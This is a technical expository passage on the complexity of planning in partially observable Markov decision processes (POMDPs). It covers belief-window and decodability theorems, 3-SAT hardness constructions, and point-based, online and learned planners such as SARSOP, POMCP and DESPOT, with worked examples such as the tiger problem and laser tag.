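A window belief only approximates the true belief, and its errors add up over a run. If the sum of absolute differences between the two beliefs is at most δ on average, the final policy loses at most 2δH² over a run of H steps, so δ = ε/(2H²) keeps the loss within ε. The window length needed to reach that δ depends on how quickly the error shrinks as the window grows. If the error halves with every few extra steps, a length proportional to log(H²/ε) is enough, but if it shrinks only like 1/L, where L is the window length, the window has to be longer than the run itself.

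Suppose there are two states, three actions and a sensor that reveals the state half the time and is otherwise blank. Each step then adds one of nine combinations of action and observation to the history. Ten readings in a row are all blank with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Otherwise, at least one of them reveals the state, and the belief computed from the last ten steps is exactly right. A planner can therefore use the 9¹⁰ possible ten-step histories, about 3.5 billion, in place of the 9¹⁰⁰ possible 100-step histories, about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵.

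Over 100 steps, the chance of seeing ten blanks in a row is about 4%, so some ten-step window policy loses at most about 4 points out of a possible 100. With a 20-step window, by the same reasoning, the loss is below 0.01 points.

The general theorem is much weaker than this for problems of ordinary size. The proof guarantees only that the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step. For γ = 1/2, 100 states, 100 steps and ε = 1, the required window is about 280 trillion steps, so the guarantee covers only an agent that keeps its full history. Such constants are by-products of the proof, and there is no reason to think that real windows need to be nearly that long. The theorem is valuable because it bounds how fast the required window grows and holds for all dynamics.

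### Why the beliefs converge

To prove that the window belief approaches the true one, Golowich and colleagues track the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

D = Σₛ b(s) log(b(s)/b′(s)),

where b is the true belief and b′ is the window's. D is zero only if the two agree. At the start of the window b′ is uniform, so D is at most log S.

Each step applies a prediction and then Bayes' rule. The prediction can't increase D, because applying the same random transition to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart. Bayes' rule can increase it. For example, suppose a sensor is right 99% of the time, one observer is 99.99% sure of state 1, and another thinks both states are equally likely. If the sensor wrongly reports state 2, the first observer is still 99% sure of state 1, but the second is now 99% sure of state 2, and D rises from 0.69 to 4.5. However, the first observer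 expects a report of state 2 only about 1% of the time, and a report of state 1 brings the two observers' beliefs much closer.

On average, D falls by exactly the divergence between the two observers' predictions of the observation. Under observability, those predictions must differ, and by Pinsker's inequality the average fall is at least γ²/2 times the square of Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|.

When D is small, the differences Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)| may be only about as large as D, so the guaranteed fall is proportional to γ²D². If D is 0.01, the fall is on the order of 0.0001. After t steps, D is roughly 1/(γ²t). This is the polynomial rate that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had obtained, and it is too slow for planning.

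Better algebra can't fix that argument, because in some cases the average of D does fall this slowly. Suppose the first observer is certain of the true state, the second has a 1% doubt, and the sensor is 75% accurate. A correct report cuts the second observer's doubt to about 0.3%, and a wrong one raises it to about 3%. The average of D falls by only 0.7%. If the doubt starts at 0.1%, the average falls by only 0.07%.

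But D has moved a long way up or down, and a different measure of progress, the average of √D, reflects this. It falls by 13.5% in the same example, and by almost the same percentage when the doubt is smaller. The average square root of a fluctuating quantity is lower than the square root of its average, so fluctuations count as progress.

Golowich and colleagues showed that at every update, either D fluctuates enough to lower the average of √D, or the two beliefs differ by an amount comparable to √D, in which case the average of D falls by a constant fraction. In both cases, the update multiplies the average of √D by about 1 − cγ²/max(1, D) for some small constant c.

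The max(1, D) factor slows convergence while D is large, and rare observations can make D large again. Allowing for this gives a window length proportional to log²(SH/ε)/γ², up to smaller terms. A second, longer proof replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives more control over large jumps. This proof removes the extra logarithm but replaces γ² with γ⁴, which produces the theorem above. Neither bound is always better, because going from 1/γ² to 1/γ⁴ can outweigh the saved logarithm. At γ = 0.1, for example, it raises that factor from 100 to 10,000.

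No proof that works through forgetting can improve the dependence on 1/γ². With two states that never change and a sensor that is right with probability 1/2 + γ, the number of steps two observers need to agree is proportional to 1/γ², just as detecting a slightly biased coin takes many tosses.

A classical result by Blackwell and Dubins from 1962 needs no condition on the sensor. It shows that an observer's predictions of future observations eventually become accurate, as long as its starting belief doesn't exclude the truth. Under observability, accurate predictions would imply accurate beliefs, but predictions can improve as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps, so this argument only gives the polynomial rate again.

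### Can a planner do better than quasipolynomial time?

Golowich and colleagues also built observable POMDPs that are hard to plan for, starting from 3-SAT (satisfiability with at most three variables per clause). Each run has a huge number of trials. In each trial, a hidden clause is drawn at random, and the agent sets the n variables in blocks of √(γn). The sensor reveals the full state with probability γ and otherwise reports a random state. The agent earns 1 point at the end if it satisfied the hidden clause in every trial.

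With 200 variables and γ = 1/2, the agent sets ten variables per step and a trial lasts 20 steps. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can repeat it in every trial and be certain to win the point. If no assignment does, the agent has to rely on learning the hidden clause. About once in a million trials, all 20 readings are random, so the agent knows nothing about the clause and fails with probability at least one over the number of clauses. There are enough trials to keep its chance of winning below 1/2. A planner that could compute the best value to within 0.1 could therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

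These POMDPs have K ≈ n⁷ · e^(2√(γn)), where K bounds the number of states, actions, observations and steps. A planner that ran in time K^(o(log K/γ)), with an exponent that grows more slowly than log K/γ, would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)). The exponential time hypothesis rules this out, so if the hypothesis holds, the quasipolynomial algorithm is close to the best possible.

The algorithms from Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier show that the hypothesis is false, so the lower bound no longer follows as stated. But the construction is still sound, and it still gives strong evidence against fast planners. For fixed γ, a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in time 2 to a power proportional to √n, while the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows almost as fast as n. Even a planner with running time K to the power (log K)^0.9 would reduce the 3-SAT exponent to about n^0.95, which is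 also far better than the new algorithms achieve. A small improvement on the exponent log K is now conceivable, but a polynomial-time planner would require a much bigger breakthrough on satisfiability.

### Telling states apart is not enough

It might seem sufficient for every two states to produce clearly different observations. Here is a sensor with six states and four symbols, where each state produces its two symbols with equal probability:

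| State | Symbols | State | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 1, 3 | A₂ | 2, 4 |
| B₁ | 1, 2 | B₂ | 3, 4 |
| C₁ | 1, 4 | C₂ | 2, 3 |

Any two of these states share at most one symbol, so the total variation distance between their observation distributions is at least 1/2. But an agent that considers A₁ and A₂ equally likely expects all four symbols equally often, and so does an agent split evenly between B₁ and B₂, so the sensor can't distinguish those two beliefs.

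Golowich and colleagues used larger sensors of this kind to hide the clauses of a formula. Each clause has two states, and the process must choose between them again at every step, a detail they leave implicit. The agent then learns nothing about which clause it faces until it satisfies that clause. If an assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent can guarantee itself 1 point. Otherwise it earns at most 1 − 1/m on average, where m is the number of clauses.

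They stated this result under the exponential time hypothesis too, but it doesn't need that assumption. The POMDP has polynomial size, so a polynomial-time planner with an error well below 1/m would imply P = NP, and a quasipolynomial-time planner with that error would solve satisfiability in quasipolynomial time.

### Guessing the state from one observation

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule, called a decoder, guesses the state correctly from a single observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The decoder may use randomness.

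Every sensor meets this condition for ρ = 1/S, since the decoder can ignore the observation and pick any of the S states. The condition is useful when ρ stays well above zero as the problem grows. In that case, planning takes time of about

(AOSH/ε)^(C log(H/ε)/ρ),

times a polynomial in the size of the input, which is again quasipolynomial.

If the agent knew that the decoder had just guessed correctly, it would know the state and could forget everything before that. It never knows this for certain, but because the guess is right with probability at least ρ in every state, the proof can split the sensor into two parts. With probability ρ/2, the reading comes from a "reveal" part, for which the guess is always right. Otherwise, it comes from a less reliable "residual" part. For example, a report that is 85% accurate is equivalent to one that is certain to be right 42.5% of the time and 74%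 accurate the rest of the time.

The chance of a reveal is the same in every state and at every step, so neither the dynamics nor the agent's choices can affect it. The probability of no reveal in L consecutive steps is (1 − ρ/2)ᴸ. If the agent knew that the last reveal happened q steps ago, it could start from the decoder's guess at that time and apply the later actions and observations, treating each later reading as residual. Call the resulting belief φ_q. The agent doesn't know q, so its actual belief is a weighted average,

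b(s) = Σ_q w_q φ_q(s),

where w_q is the probability, given the whole history, that the last reveal happened q steps ago.

Each φ_q depends only on data from the last q steps. Older data affects the belief only through the roughly L weights. After each observation, Bayes' rule sets the new weight for q = 0 from the probability that the observation was a reveal, and moves the old weight for each q to q + 1, adjusted for how well φ_q predicted the observation. The agent therefore needs to keep only the weights and the last L actions, observations and guesses. Near the start of a run, it also allows for the possibility that no reveal has happened yet.

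To get a finite table, the planner rounds the weights and runs Bellman's recursion over all combinations of a window and rounded weights. It treats a run as over after L steps without a reveal, which lowers the expected reward by at most H²(1 − ρ/2)ᴸ. Dobson and colleagues set L to (2/ρ) log(4H²/ε) and round the weights to within a total of ε/(8H²). The cut-off and the rounding then each lower the expected reward by at most ε/4. If the decoder guesses at random, a last step fixes its guess for each observation at each time in turn, choosing one that doesn't lower the expected reward.

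For ρ = 1/2, a horizon of 100 and ε = 1, the window is 43 steps, far fewer than 280 trillion. But with 20 states, 3 actions and 21 observations, the proof allows for roughly 10³⁸⁹ memory states, each a combination of a window and weights, while there are only about 10¹⁸⁰ full histories. At a horizon of 1,000, it allows for roughly 10⁶⁷³ memory states, compared with 10¹⁷⁹⁹ full histories. The bound is therefore smaller than the number of histories when the horizon is long enough, but the table is still far too large to use in this form.

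### Old data can matter without being stored

This method doesn't require forgetting. Dobson and colleagues give an example in which a compact memory is enough even though two observers take a very long time to agree.

The hidden states form two groups of n states each. At every step, the state moves to a random member of its own group, so the group never changes. Half the time, the sensor narrows the state down to two possibilities, one from each group. Otherwise, it gives a signal that slightly favours one group, with a bias proportional to 1/√n. An observer needs a number of steps proportional to n to find out which group the state is in. A planner that relied on forgetting would need a window about as long as the number of states.

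But whenever the sensor reading leaves two possibilities, the decoder can pick one and be right half the time, so ρ is at least 1/4 regardless of the number of states. The window contains guesses from both groups, so the weights the agent gives them retain evidence it gathered about the group thousands of steps ago.

The example came out of an attempt to extend the work on observability to a version that compares distributions by Euclidean distance. That version is easy to compute and guarantees decodability, but the two groups show that it doesn't guarantee fast forgetting. Dobson and colleagues report that ChatGPT suggested the main strategy for planning under this version, and that they recognised that the strategy applied to all decodable sensors.

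### What decodability covers and how to check it

Every γ-observable sensor is decodable with ρ at least γ²/9, so the new theorem also gives quasipolynomial planning for observable POMDPs. To prove the bound, Dobson and colleagues use the observation to give each state a score that averages 1 if that state is the true one and 0 otherwise. Observability keeps the scores from becoming too large. The decoder then picks each state with probability proportional to the square of its score.

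The bound can be loose. For γ = 1/2 it gives a ρ of about 0.03, but a sensor that reveals the state half the time has a ρ of at least 0.5. The older algorithm also has a better guarantee for some observable problems, such as those with very long horizons.

Decodability also includes the sensors studied by Burago and colleagues. If each observation can come from at most m states, a decoder that picks one of them at random is right with probability at least 1/m. The sensor can be random, a case their 1996 result didn't cover.

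The tiger problem is decodable but not observable. After the agent opens a door, the next observation carries no information about the tiger's new position, so γ is zero at that step. A decoder can still guess the tiger's side. It is right half the time after a door opens, when it can only flip a coin, and 85% of the time after listening, so ρ is 1/2.

Decodability also allows fewer observations than states, but not many fewer. The decoder's success probabilities over all S states sum to at least ρS and at most the number of observations O, so ρ is at most O/S. In laser tag that limit is 30/870, or 3.4%, and for a horizon of 100 and ε = 1 the formula for L gives more than 600 steps. Neither theorem helps with a problem like this.

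Decodability is practical to check because a linear program can find the largest ρ for a given sensor, and a decoder that achieves it, in polynomial time. The variables are ρ and the probability of guessing each state after each observation. The linear constraints are that the guessing probabilities for each observation add up to 1 and that the decoder succeeds with probability at least ρ in every state.

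Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best γ is NP-hard. Their proof uses a sensor based on a network of points joined by links, where the hidden state is one of the points. The sensor picks a link at random and reports "plus" if the state is at one end, "minus" if it is at the other, and the result of a coin flip between the two if it is at neither. The beliefs that are hardest to tell apart are "somewhere in this part of the network" and "somewhere in the rest", for a division that cuts few links relative to the sizes of the two parts. Finding the best γ therefore means finding the best such division, which is known to be NP-hard.

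### Exact values are still hard

These algorithms don't contradict Bovy and colleagues' result that planning is PSPACE-hard even if the sensor reveals the state half the time, because that result is for computing the exact value. A sensor that reveals the state half the time has γ and ρ of at least 1/2, so the algorithms find an ε-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time.

The proof depends on the rare runs without any revelation. These occur with probability 2⁻ᴴ, so the original POMDP's gap between true and false formulas is multiplied by that factor. For a false formula as large as the earlier one, with 20 coin flips and 82 steps, the guaranteed gap is only about 5 × 10⁻³³.

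If a planner sets ε below 2⁻ᴴ to detect such a gap, the window length, which grows with log(1/ε), becomes at least proportional to the horizon. The quasipolynomial algorithm then takes exponential time, as the hardness result would suggest. An agent that only needs to come within 1 point, or a millionth of a point, of the optimum can ignore these cases.

Without a condition on the sensor, accepting a small error offers no such escape, because approximation is then PSPACE-hard too.

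### How little memory could be enough?

Both algorithms have bounded planning time, but an agent might need less memory while acting than they give it. Suppose that the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and observations are all at most K, and that γ or ρ and the allowed error are fixed. An agent running either policy then stores about log K recent steps at about log K bits each, so its memory in bits is proportional to (log K)². Dobson and colleagues ask whether a matching lower bound exists.

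In the tracking task studied by Kutay and colleagues, an agent needs about log₂ K bits, because it performs substantially worse with even one bit too few to store the object's position. That leaves a gap between log K and (log K)². If the lower figure were always enough, every POMDP with a good sensor would have a near-optimal controller with only polynomially many memory states.

When the formula in the 3-SAT construction is satisfiable, the winning agent repeats one fixed assignment and needs only a clock. The difficulty lies entirely in finding that policy, so the construction can't settle how much memory optimal policies need in general.

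## How do working planners avoid considering every history?

Practical planners concentrate on a small sample of beliefs, simulated futures or training runs. They usually work well, but without a useful guarantee. The planners with the strongest guarantees need tables far too large to build. According to Shani and colleagues, solvers once struggled with more than about a dozen states, and planners that work on selected beliefs raised that limit to many thousands.

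### Planning for selected beliefs

An exact backup finds the best plan for every belief, including beliefs the agent will never hold. Point-based value iteration, which Pineau and colleagues introduced in 2003, plans only for a list of beliefs:

1. Start with the agent's initial belief and one α-vector whose entries are no higher than the worst possible total reward.
2. Back up at each belief on the list. For each action and observation, find the old vector with the highest value at the updated belief. Combine these into one vector per action, and keep only the best action's vector.
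3. After enough backups, add beliefs that the agent could reach in one step from those on the list, roughly doubling its length.
4. Repeat until the policy is good enough or time runs out.

In the undiscounted tiger problem with two steps left, a backup at a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left produces the vector (7.35, −16.85) found earlier. The planner compares three candidates, one for each first action, instead of 27 policy trees, and the vector it chooses is best for a wide range of beliefs.

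With S states, A actions, O observations, N old vectors and B beliefs, a round of point-based backups takes about S²AON steps to transform the old vectors and SAONB steps to choose among them. In laser tag, with 203 vectors and 256 beliefs, the total is at most 30 billion multiplications. An exact backup from the same vectors could create 8 × 10⁶⁹ candidates, while the point-based planner keeps at most one vector per belief, or 256 in total, however many rounds it runs.

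### What the spacing of the beliefs guarantees

The planner can go wrong at a belief b′ that is not on the list, because it may have discarded the best vector there, α′. Let b be the nearest belief on the list and α the vector kept for it. Since α is at least as good as α′ at b, the loss at b′ is at most

Σₛ [α′(s) − α(s)] [b′(s) − b(s)].

No two entries can differ by more than (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − β), where Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. If δ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the list, measured by the sum of absolute differences, one round of backups adds an error of at most δ(Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − β). Later rounds carry over old errors, discounted by β, so the total is at most

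δ(Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − β)².

This bounds the error in the estimated value relative to exact value iteration over the same number of steps.

For the tiger problem at β = 0.95, the bound is 44,000δ, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point at every belief would take about 44,000 evenly spaced beliefs. Yet the five beliefs for leads from −2 to +2 are enough to find the optimal value of 19.4, because an agent following the optimal policy never reaches any others.

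The method limits the curse of history by capping the number of vectors, so planning for more steps takes more rounds but doesn't make each round larger. It is still subject to the curse of dimensionality, because the number of beliefs needed to keep δ small can grow exponentially with the number of states. The computation needed to transform each vector also grows with the square of the number of states. In 2003, Pineau and colleagues concluded, contrary to their expectations, that the next obstacle was the number of physical states.

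### Laser tag and a search for a patient

In the laser tag problem, the robot loses 1 point per move, gains 10 for tagging its opponent and loses 10 for a failed attempt. In 2006, Pineau and colleagues compared their planner with several others on this problem. One of the others, QMDP, chooses each action as if the true state will become visible after the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information for later.

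Perseus and HSVI (heuristic search value iteration) are newer point-based planners. Perseus collects a large random sample of reachable beliefs, then backs up a few at a time until the value of every belief in the sample has improved. One new vector often improves the value of many beliefs, so Perseus doesn't have to back up every one. HSVI uses upper and lower bounds on the optimal value to decide which beliefs to visit.

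| Planner | Average discounted reward | Opponent tagged | Planning time (seconds) | Beliefs | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | −16.62 | 19% | 1.33 | – | 5 |
| Point-based value iteration | −6.75 | 100% | 8,946 | 256 | 203 |
| Perseus | −6.85 | Not reported | 3,076 | 10,000 | 205 |
| HSVI | −6.37 | 100% | 10,113 | Not reported | 1,657 |

Some of these times come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable. But the gap between QMDP and the rest is much too large to be explained by differences in hardware.

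On a smaller maze called Hallway, point-based value iteration earned a reward of 0.51 after 19 seconds of planning. Incremental pruning, an exact method, earned 0.161 after more than 24 hours, because it had completed only a few steps of lookahead.

The choice of beliefs mattered a lot in laser tag. When Pineau and colleagues drew beliefs at random from the whole belief space, the reward didn't improve even with more than 4,000 of them. Their best method considers beliefs one step ahead of the current list and adds the one expected to reduce the error bound most, taking into account how likely the agent is to reach it. With this method, the reward levelled off at about 250 beliefs. The error estimate became better than a trivial limit only after the list had more beliefs than there were states, so the planner couldn't show that the policy was good until well after the reward had levelled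 off.

They also used a 676-state model to plan for a nursing-home robot that has to find a patient and deliver a message. In one simulated run, the robot reached a doorway, searched the room, came back to almost the same spot and then continued down the corridor. By then, its belief about the patient had changed. Under QMDP, the robot ended up waiting at the doorway, because the patient was about equally likely to be in each of three directions and the policy assigned no value to ruling one out.

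### Bounds from both sides

A point-based planner that starts from a low value estimate produces only a lower bound on the optimal value. HSVI also maintains an upper bound and stops when the two are within ε of each other at the starting belief. As Smith and Simmons (2012) describe in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, first presented in 2005, HSVI searches by trying the action with the highest upper bound at each belief and following the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap. It then performs backups along the path on its way back to the start.

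Discounting lets HSVI accept a wider gap at distant beliefs. At β = 0.95, the gap at a belief 50 steps away can be 13 times ε. Smith and Simmons used the same idea to prove an error bound in which the spacing between beliefs can grow with their distance from the start, though this bound has a larger constant and requires more rounds of backups. Separately, faster code and bounds that are quicker to compute made HSVI over 300 times faster on one problem in which a rover collects rocks.

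SARSOP, introduced in 2008, narrows the search further, to the beliefs an optimal agent would visit. These may be only a few of the beliefs that are reachable in principle. The name stands for "successive approximations of the reachable space under optimal policies" (*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2026). Identifying these beliefs in advance would require an optimal policy, which SARSOP doesn't yet have, so it keeps revising its estimate of the set (*Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs*, 2026).

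The upper bound is often harder to improve because it has to hold for every possible policy. In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) ran the same version of SARSOP from different initial upper bounds. The usual bound assumes that the agent learns the true state one step late. In the tiger problem, this gives 87.2, far above the true value of 19.4. Their alternative assumes a two-step delay, which lowers the bound to 49.6 but takes longer to compute.

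The reported running times include computing the initial bound. SARSOP solved one small maintenance problem in 106 seconds with the new bound and 616 seconds with the old one. On nine larger problems, it had not closed the gap after an hour with either bound, but the new one left a smaller gap on eight of them. The remaining gaps ranged from 8% to 135% of the lower bound. A policy with a wide gap may still be close to optimal, but the bounds don't prove that it is.

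### Searching while acting

The planners above prepare a policy before the agent starts. An online planner instead chooses one action for the current belief, waits for the observation, and plans again. An agent that acts for 100 steps needs 100 searches, and it never has to plan for histories that didn't happen.

Each search still faces a tree of possible futures. For laser tag, looking ten steps ahead could mean 5.8 × 10²¹ histories. POMCP, which Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), introduced, samples this tree with a simulator. One simulation goes as follows:

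1. Draw a state from the agent's current belief.
2. Choose an action, and let the simulator draw the next state, the observation and the reward.
3. Continue along the matching branch of the tree until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in it. Add that history.
4. Finish the run with a simple policy, such as random actions, and update the average total reward of every history and action along the path.

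Within the tree, POMCP picks the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) + c √(log N(h)/N(ha)).

Here V(ha) is the average total reward after taking action a at history h, and N counts visits. The second term is a bonus that is larger for actions the planner has tried less often, and the constant c scales it. At a history visited 100 times, an action tried 10 times gets three times the bonus of one tried 90 times.

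The search never loops over all the observations. Likely observations come up often in simulation and get detailed subtrees, while unlikely ones get small subtrees or none. A search of 100,000 simulations adds at most 100,000 histories to the tree, however many are possible.

Silver and Veness also represent the belief with samples, using a collection of states called particles. After a real action and observation, POMCP simulates that action from randomly chosen particles and keeps the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one. This avoids summing over all states, so POMCP could plan for a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a version of PacMan with about 10⁵⁶.

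The method has trouble when exact matches are rare. If the real observation had a probability of one in a million, collecting 1,000 matching particles would take about a billion simulations. The collection can also lose variety over a long run until no particle is close to the true state. Silver and Veness add new particles, for example by slightly altering existing ones.

POMCP's values provably converge to the optimal ones for any finite horizon, provided the belief is exactly right and the exploration constant c is suitable. The theorem guarantees little about a search of realistic length. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) points out that, in the worst case, the time to converge grows like a tower of exponentials. This can happen when early samples of a good action look poor and the planner almost stops trying it.

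Problems that require a long, specific series of actions before any reward are therefore difficult for POMCP. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) tested it on a three-dimensional maze in which the agent has poor information about its position. In 100 runs per setting, POMCP succeeded 7% to 13% of the time, and increasing its planning time from 2 to 10 seconds made no clear difference. The paper's planner succeeded in 71% of runs with 1 second of planning time and 94% with 15 seconds.

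The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because POMCP chose among 16 straight-line moves while the new planner used a heuristic to propose moves. The heuristic alone succeeded in only 29% of runs, and another planner that used it succeeded in only 26% to 39%, so the heuristic doesn't explain most of the new planner's advantage.

Large sets of actions are a further difficulty, because POMCP tries every action at a history once before its formula starts to favour the better ones. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) used a task for two rovers with 625 joint actions, so POMCP must visit a history 625 times before it can favour better actions. The paper's planner, which runs many simulations in parallel, clearly beat POMCP and a parallel version of DESPOT at every planning time from 0.01 to 1 second per step, in 200 trials per planner.

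### Searching a fixed set of scenarios

DESPOT, first published in 2013, draws its random numbers before the search begins. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 that determine the outcome of every later chance event.

In the tiger problem, one scenario might place the tiger on the left and contain the numbers 0.31, 0.92 and 0.40. A report is correct if its number is below 0.85, so an agent that listens three times will hear "left", "right", "left". The planner tests every plan it considers on the same scenarios, so all the plans face the same tiger positions and random numbers.

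With K scenarios, each sequence of actions produces at most K sequences of observations. A tree of depth D therefore has on the order of AᴰK nodes, instead of (AO)ᴰ. For laser tag with ten steps and 500 scenarios, that is about 5 billion nodes instead of 5.8 × 10²¹. The number still grows exponentially with depth because of the actions, so DESPOT uses upper and lower bounds to decide which parts of the tree to build.

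A small set of scenarios can mislead the planner because, after several observations, a branch may contain only one scenario. The planner can then choose the perfect actions for that scenario's hidden state, even though a real agent with the same history would not know the state. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the size of the plan, so it keeps a branch supported by only a few scenarios only if the branch improves the estimated reward by more than the penalty for its extra nodes.

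The guarantee depends on whether a small plan is good enough. Ye and colleagues proved that if some near-optimal policy tree has M nodes at which the agent chooses an action, a number of scenarios proportional to M log(MAO) is enough for near-optimal lookahead. For laser tag and a tree of 100 nodes, M log(MAO) is about 960. A complete ten-step tree with 30 observations has 2 × 10¹³ nodes, and a problem that needs all of them could require an exponential number of scenarios. In their experiments, 500 scenarios were sometimes enough even for very large problems.

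Planning with sampled scenarios can miss rare disasters. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 500 scenarios misses it about 95% of the time, and the planner then ignores it however severe it is. Continuous observations also cause trouble, because two scenarios almost never produce exactly the same reading, so after one simulated step each branch contains a single scenario. The planner then acts much like QMDP, as if the state will soon be known, and undervalues gathering information.

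### A comparison of offline and online planners

A comparison in *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows this weakness. In its Light Dark problem, an agent moves along a line towards a target and gets accurate position readings only in a lit region, so it may do better by going there first. DESPOT scored 2.66, the lowest of the five planners that could run.

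Online planners had 3 seconds per step, and offline planners had one to six hours in total, depending on the problem. POMCGS, You et al.'s own planner, also works offline. Like POMCP, it runs simulations, but it merges histories with similar beliefs, so its tree becomes a finite-state controller. POMCPOW extends POMCP to continuous problems, and AdaOPS is another online planner that merges similar beliefs.

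| Problem | States | SARSOP (offline) | POMCGS (offline) | DESPOT (online) | POMCPOW (online) | AdaOPS (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 21.45 | 21.13 | 21.08 | 20.55 | 20.93 |
| RockSample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 21.56 | 19.24 | 20.55 | 19.51 | 20.17 |
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | Could not run | 16.28 | 18.32 | 16.57 | 17.81 |
| Light Dark | Infinite | Could not run | 3.74 | 2.66 | 3.29 | 3.76 |
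| Laser Tag with distance readings | 5,830 | Could not run | −19.42 | −9.14 | −9.46 | −8.82 |

In RockSample, a rover has to use a noisy sensor to find out which rocks are valuable. SARSOP did best on the two smaller versions, but it needs the full probability tables, and the largest model was too big to generate and store. The other planners can work with a simulator instead. Some of the differences between planners are small compared with the uncertainty in their average scores, which is more than 1 point for POMCGS on all three versions.

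This Laser Tag model differs from the one with 870 states. The robot doesn't know its own position, and its sensor returns eight noisy distances, so there are about 1.5 million possible observations. POMCGS has to group these observations in advance, whereas an online planner only has to respond to the reading that arrives. POMCGS failed to produce a complete policy for tagging the target. It did fairly well on the version of RockSample with 7 million states, so the number of observations caused it more trouble than the number of states.

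### Learning what to remember

An agent can learn to summarize its history from experience instead of computing a belief. A recurrent neural network does this by storing a list of numbers as its memory. At each step, it computes a new list from the old one, the last action and the latest observation, then uses the new list to choose an action. Training runs the agent many times and adjusts the network to increase the agent's total reward.

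A transformer, by contrast, processes a window of past actions and observations at each step and learns how much weight to give each one. It can use a detail from far back as long as that detail is still in the window. Once the detail drops out, a plain transformer can no longer use it, just like any other window policy.

Neither kind of network needs a list of histories. A million 20-step training runs in the tiger problem can cover at most a million of the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible histories, so the network has to treat new histories like similar ones it has seen. This works if the network has learned the similarities that matter for choosing an action, which training does not guarantee in general.

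Trained memories appear to contain something like a belief. In *Recurrent Networks, Hidden States and Beliefs in Partially Observable Environments* (2022), Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions. During training, the networks' memories shared more information with the correct beliefs about the parts of the state that mattered for reward, and agents whose memories shared more of it received more reward. Information about irrelevant parts of the state declined.

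In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict sequences produced by a hidden process. They could read the correct beliefs about the process's state from the networks' internal activity with a simple linear formula. These transformers made predictions but didn't choose actions.

Even if a belief can be read from a network's memory, the network may not use it to act. An agent also doesn't need the whole belief to earn a high reward. For example, a network that has learned the five-value counter plays the tiger problem optimally. But if the penalty for meeting the tiger rose sharply, a planner with the full belief could adapt its policy at once, while the network would need to learn a new memory.

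In a simulator, training can also use the true state, which the agent won't see when deployed. One method trains a student to copy a teacher that sees the state. This fails in the tiger problem because the teacher always opens the safe door and never listens, so the student learns only that each door is right half the time. The student then opens doors at random, and its expected discounted total reward is −900, compared with 19.4 for the optimal policy.

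A safer method gives the true state only to a critic, a second network that scores the agent's behaviour during training. The critic should also receive the history. If it receives only the state, it gives the same score whether or not the agent's observations have revealed where the tiger is, so it cannot reward the agent for gathering information.

A learned policy comes with no upper bound, so its score is easier to interpret next to that of a strong planner. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* uses SARSOP for this comparison, adds a one-step lookahead before each action to improve the policy at beliefs that planning did not cover, and treats the result as a near-optimal baseline.

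### Why good results don't contradict the hardness theorems

The hardness theorems are about the worst case, so a planner may still do well on problems with helpful structure. In RockSample, for example, the rocks don't change while the rover checks them, so a planner can combine repeated readings of a rock much as it would combine repeated reports about the tiger.

The planners also accept policies that may be suboptimal, whereas the theorems about exact planning concern optimal ones. On the 11-rock version of RockSample, DESPOT's reward was about 5% below SARSOP's. A user may accept such a loss, but even approximate planning is PSPACE-hard in general.

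Online planning avoids writing down a complete policy. In the task of repeating 20 random bits, an online planner that has seen the bits needs to find only one list of 20 answers, not all 1,048,576 possible lists. It can also choose each answer separately.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's Corollary 1 also covers programs that compute each action on demand, so these planners do not avoid it. In a POMDP built from a difficult quantified formula, a single decision may depend on how the agent could respond to every later sequence of coin flips. Sampling a few hundred of those sequences can miss the one that defeats the chosen action. DESPOT's guarantee helps there only if some small policy tree is nearly optimal, and the definition of a POMDP does not ensure that one exists.
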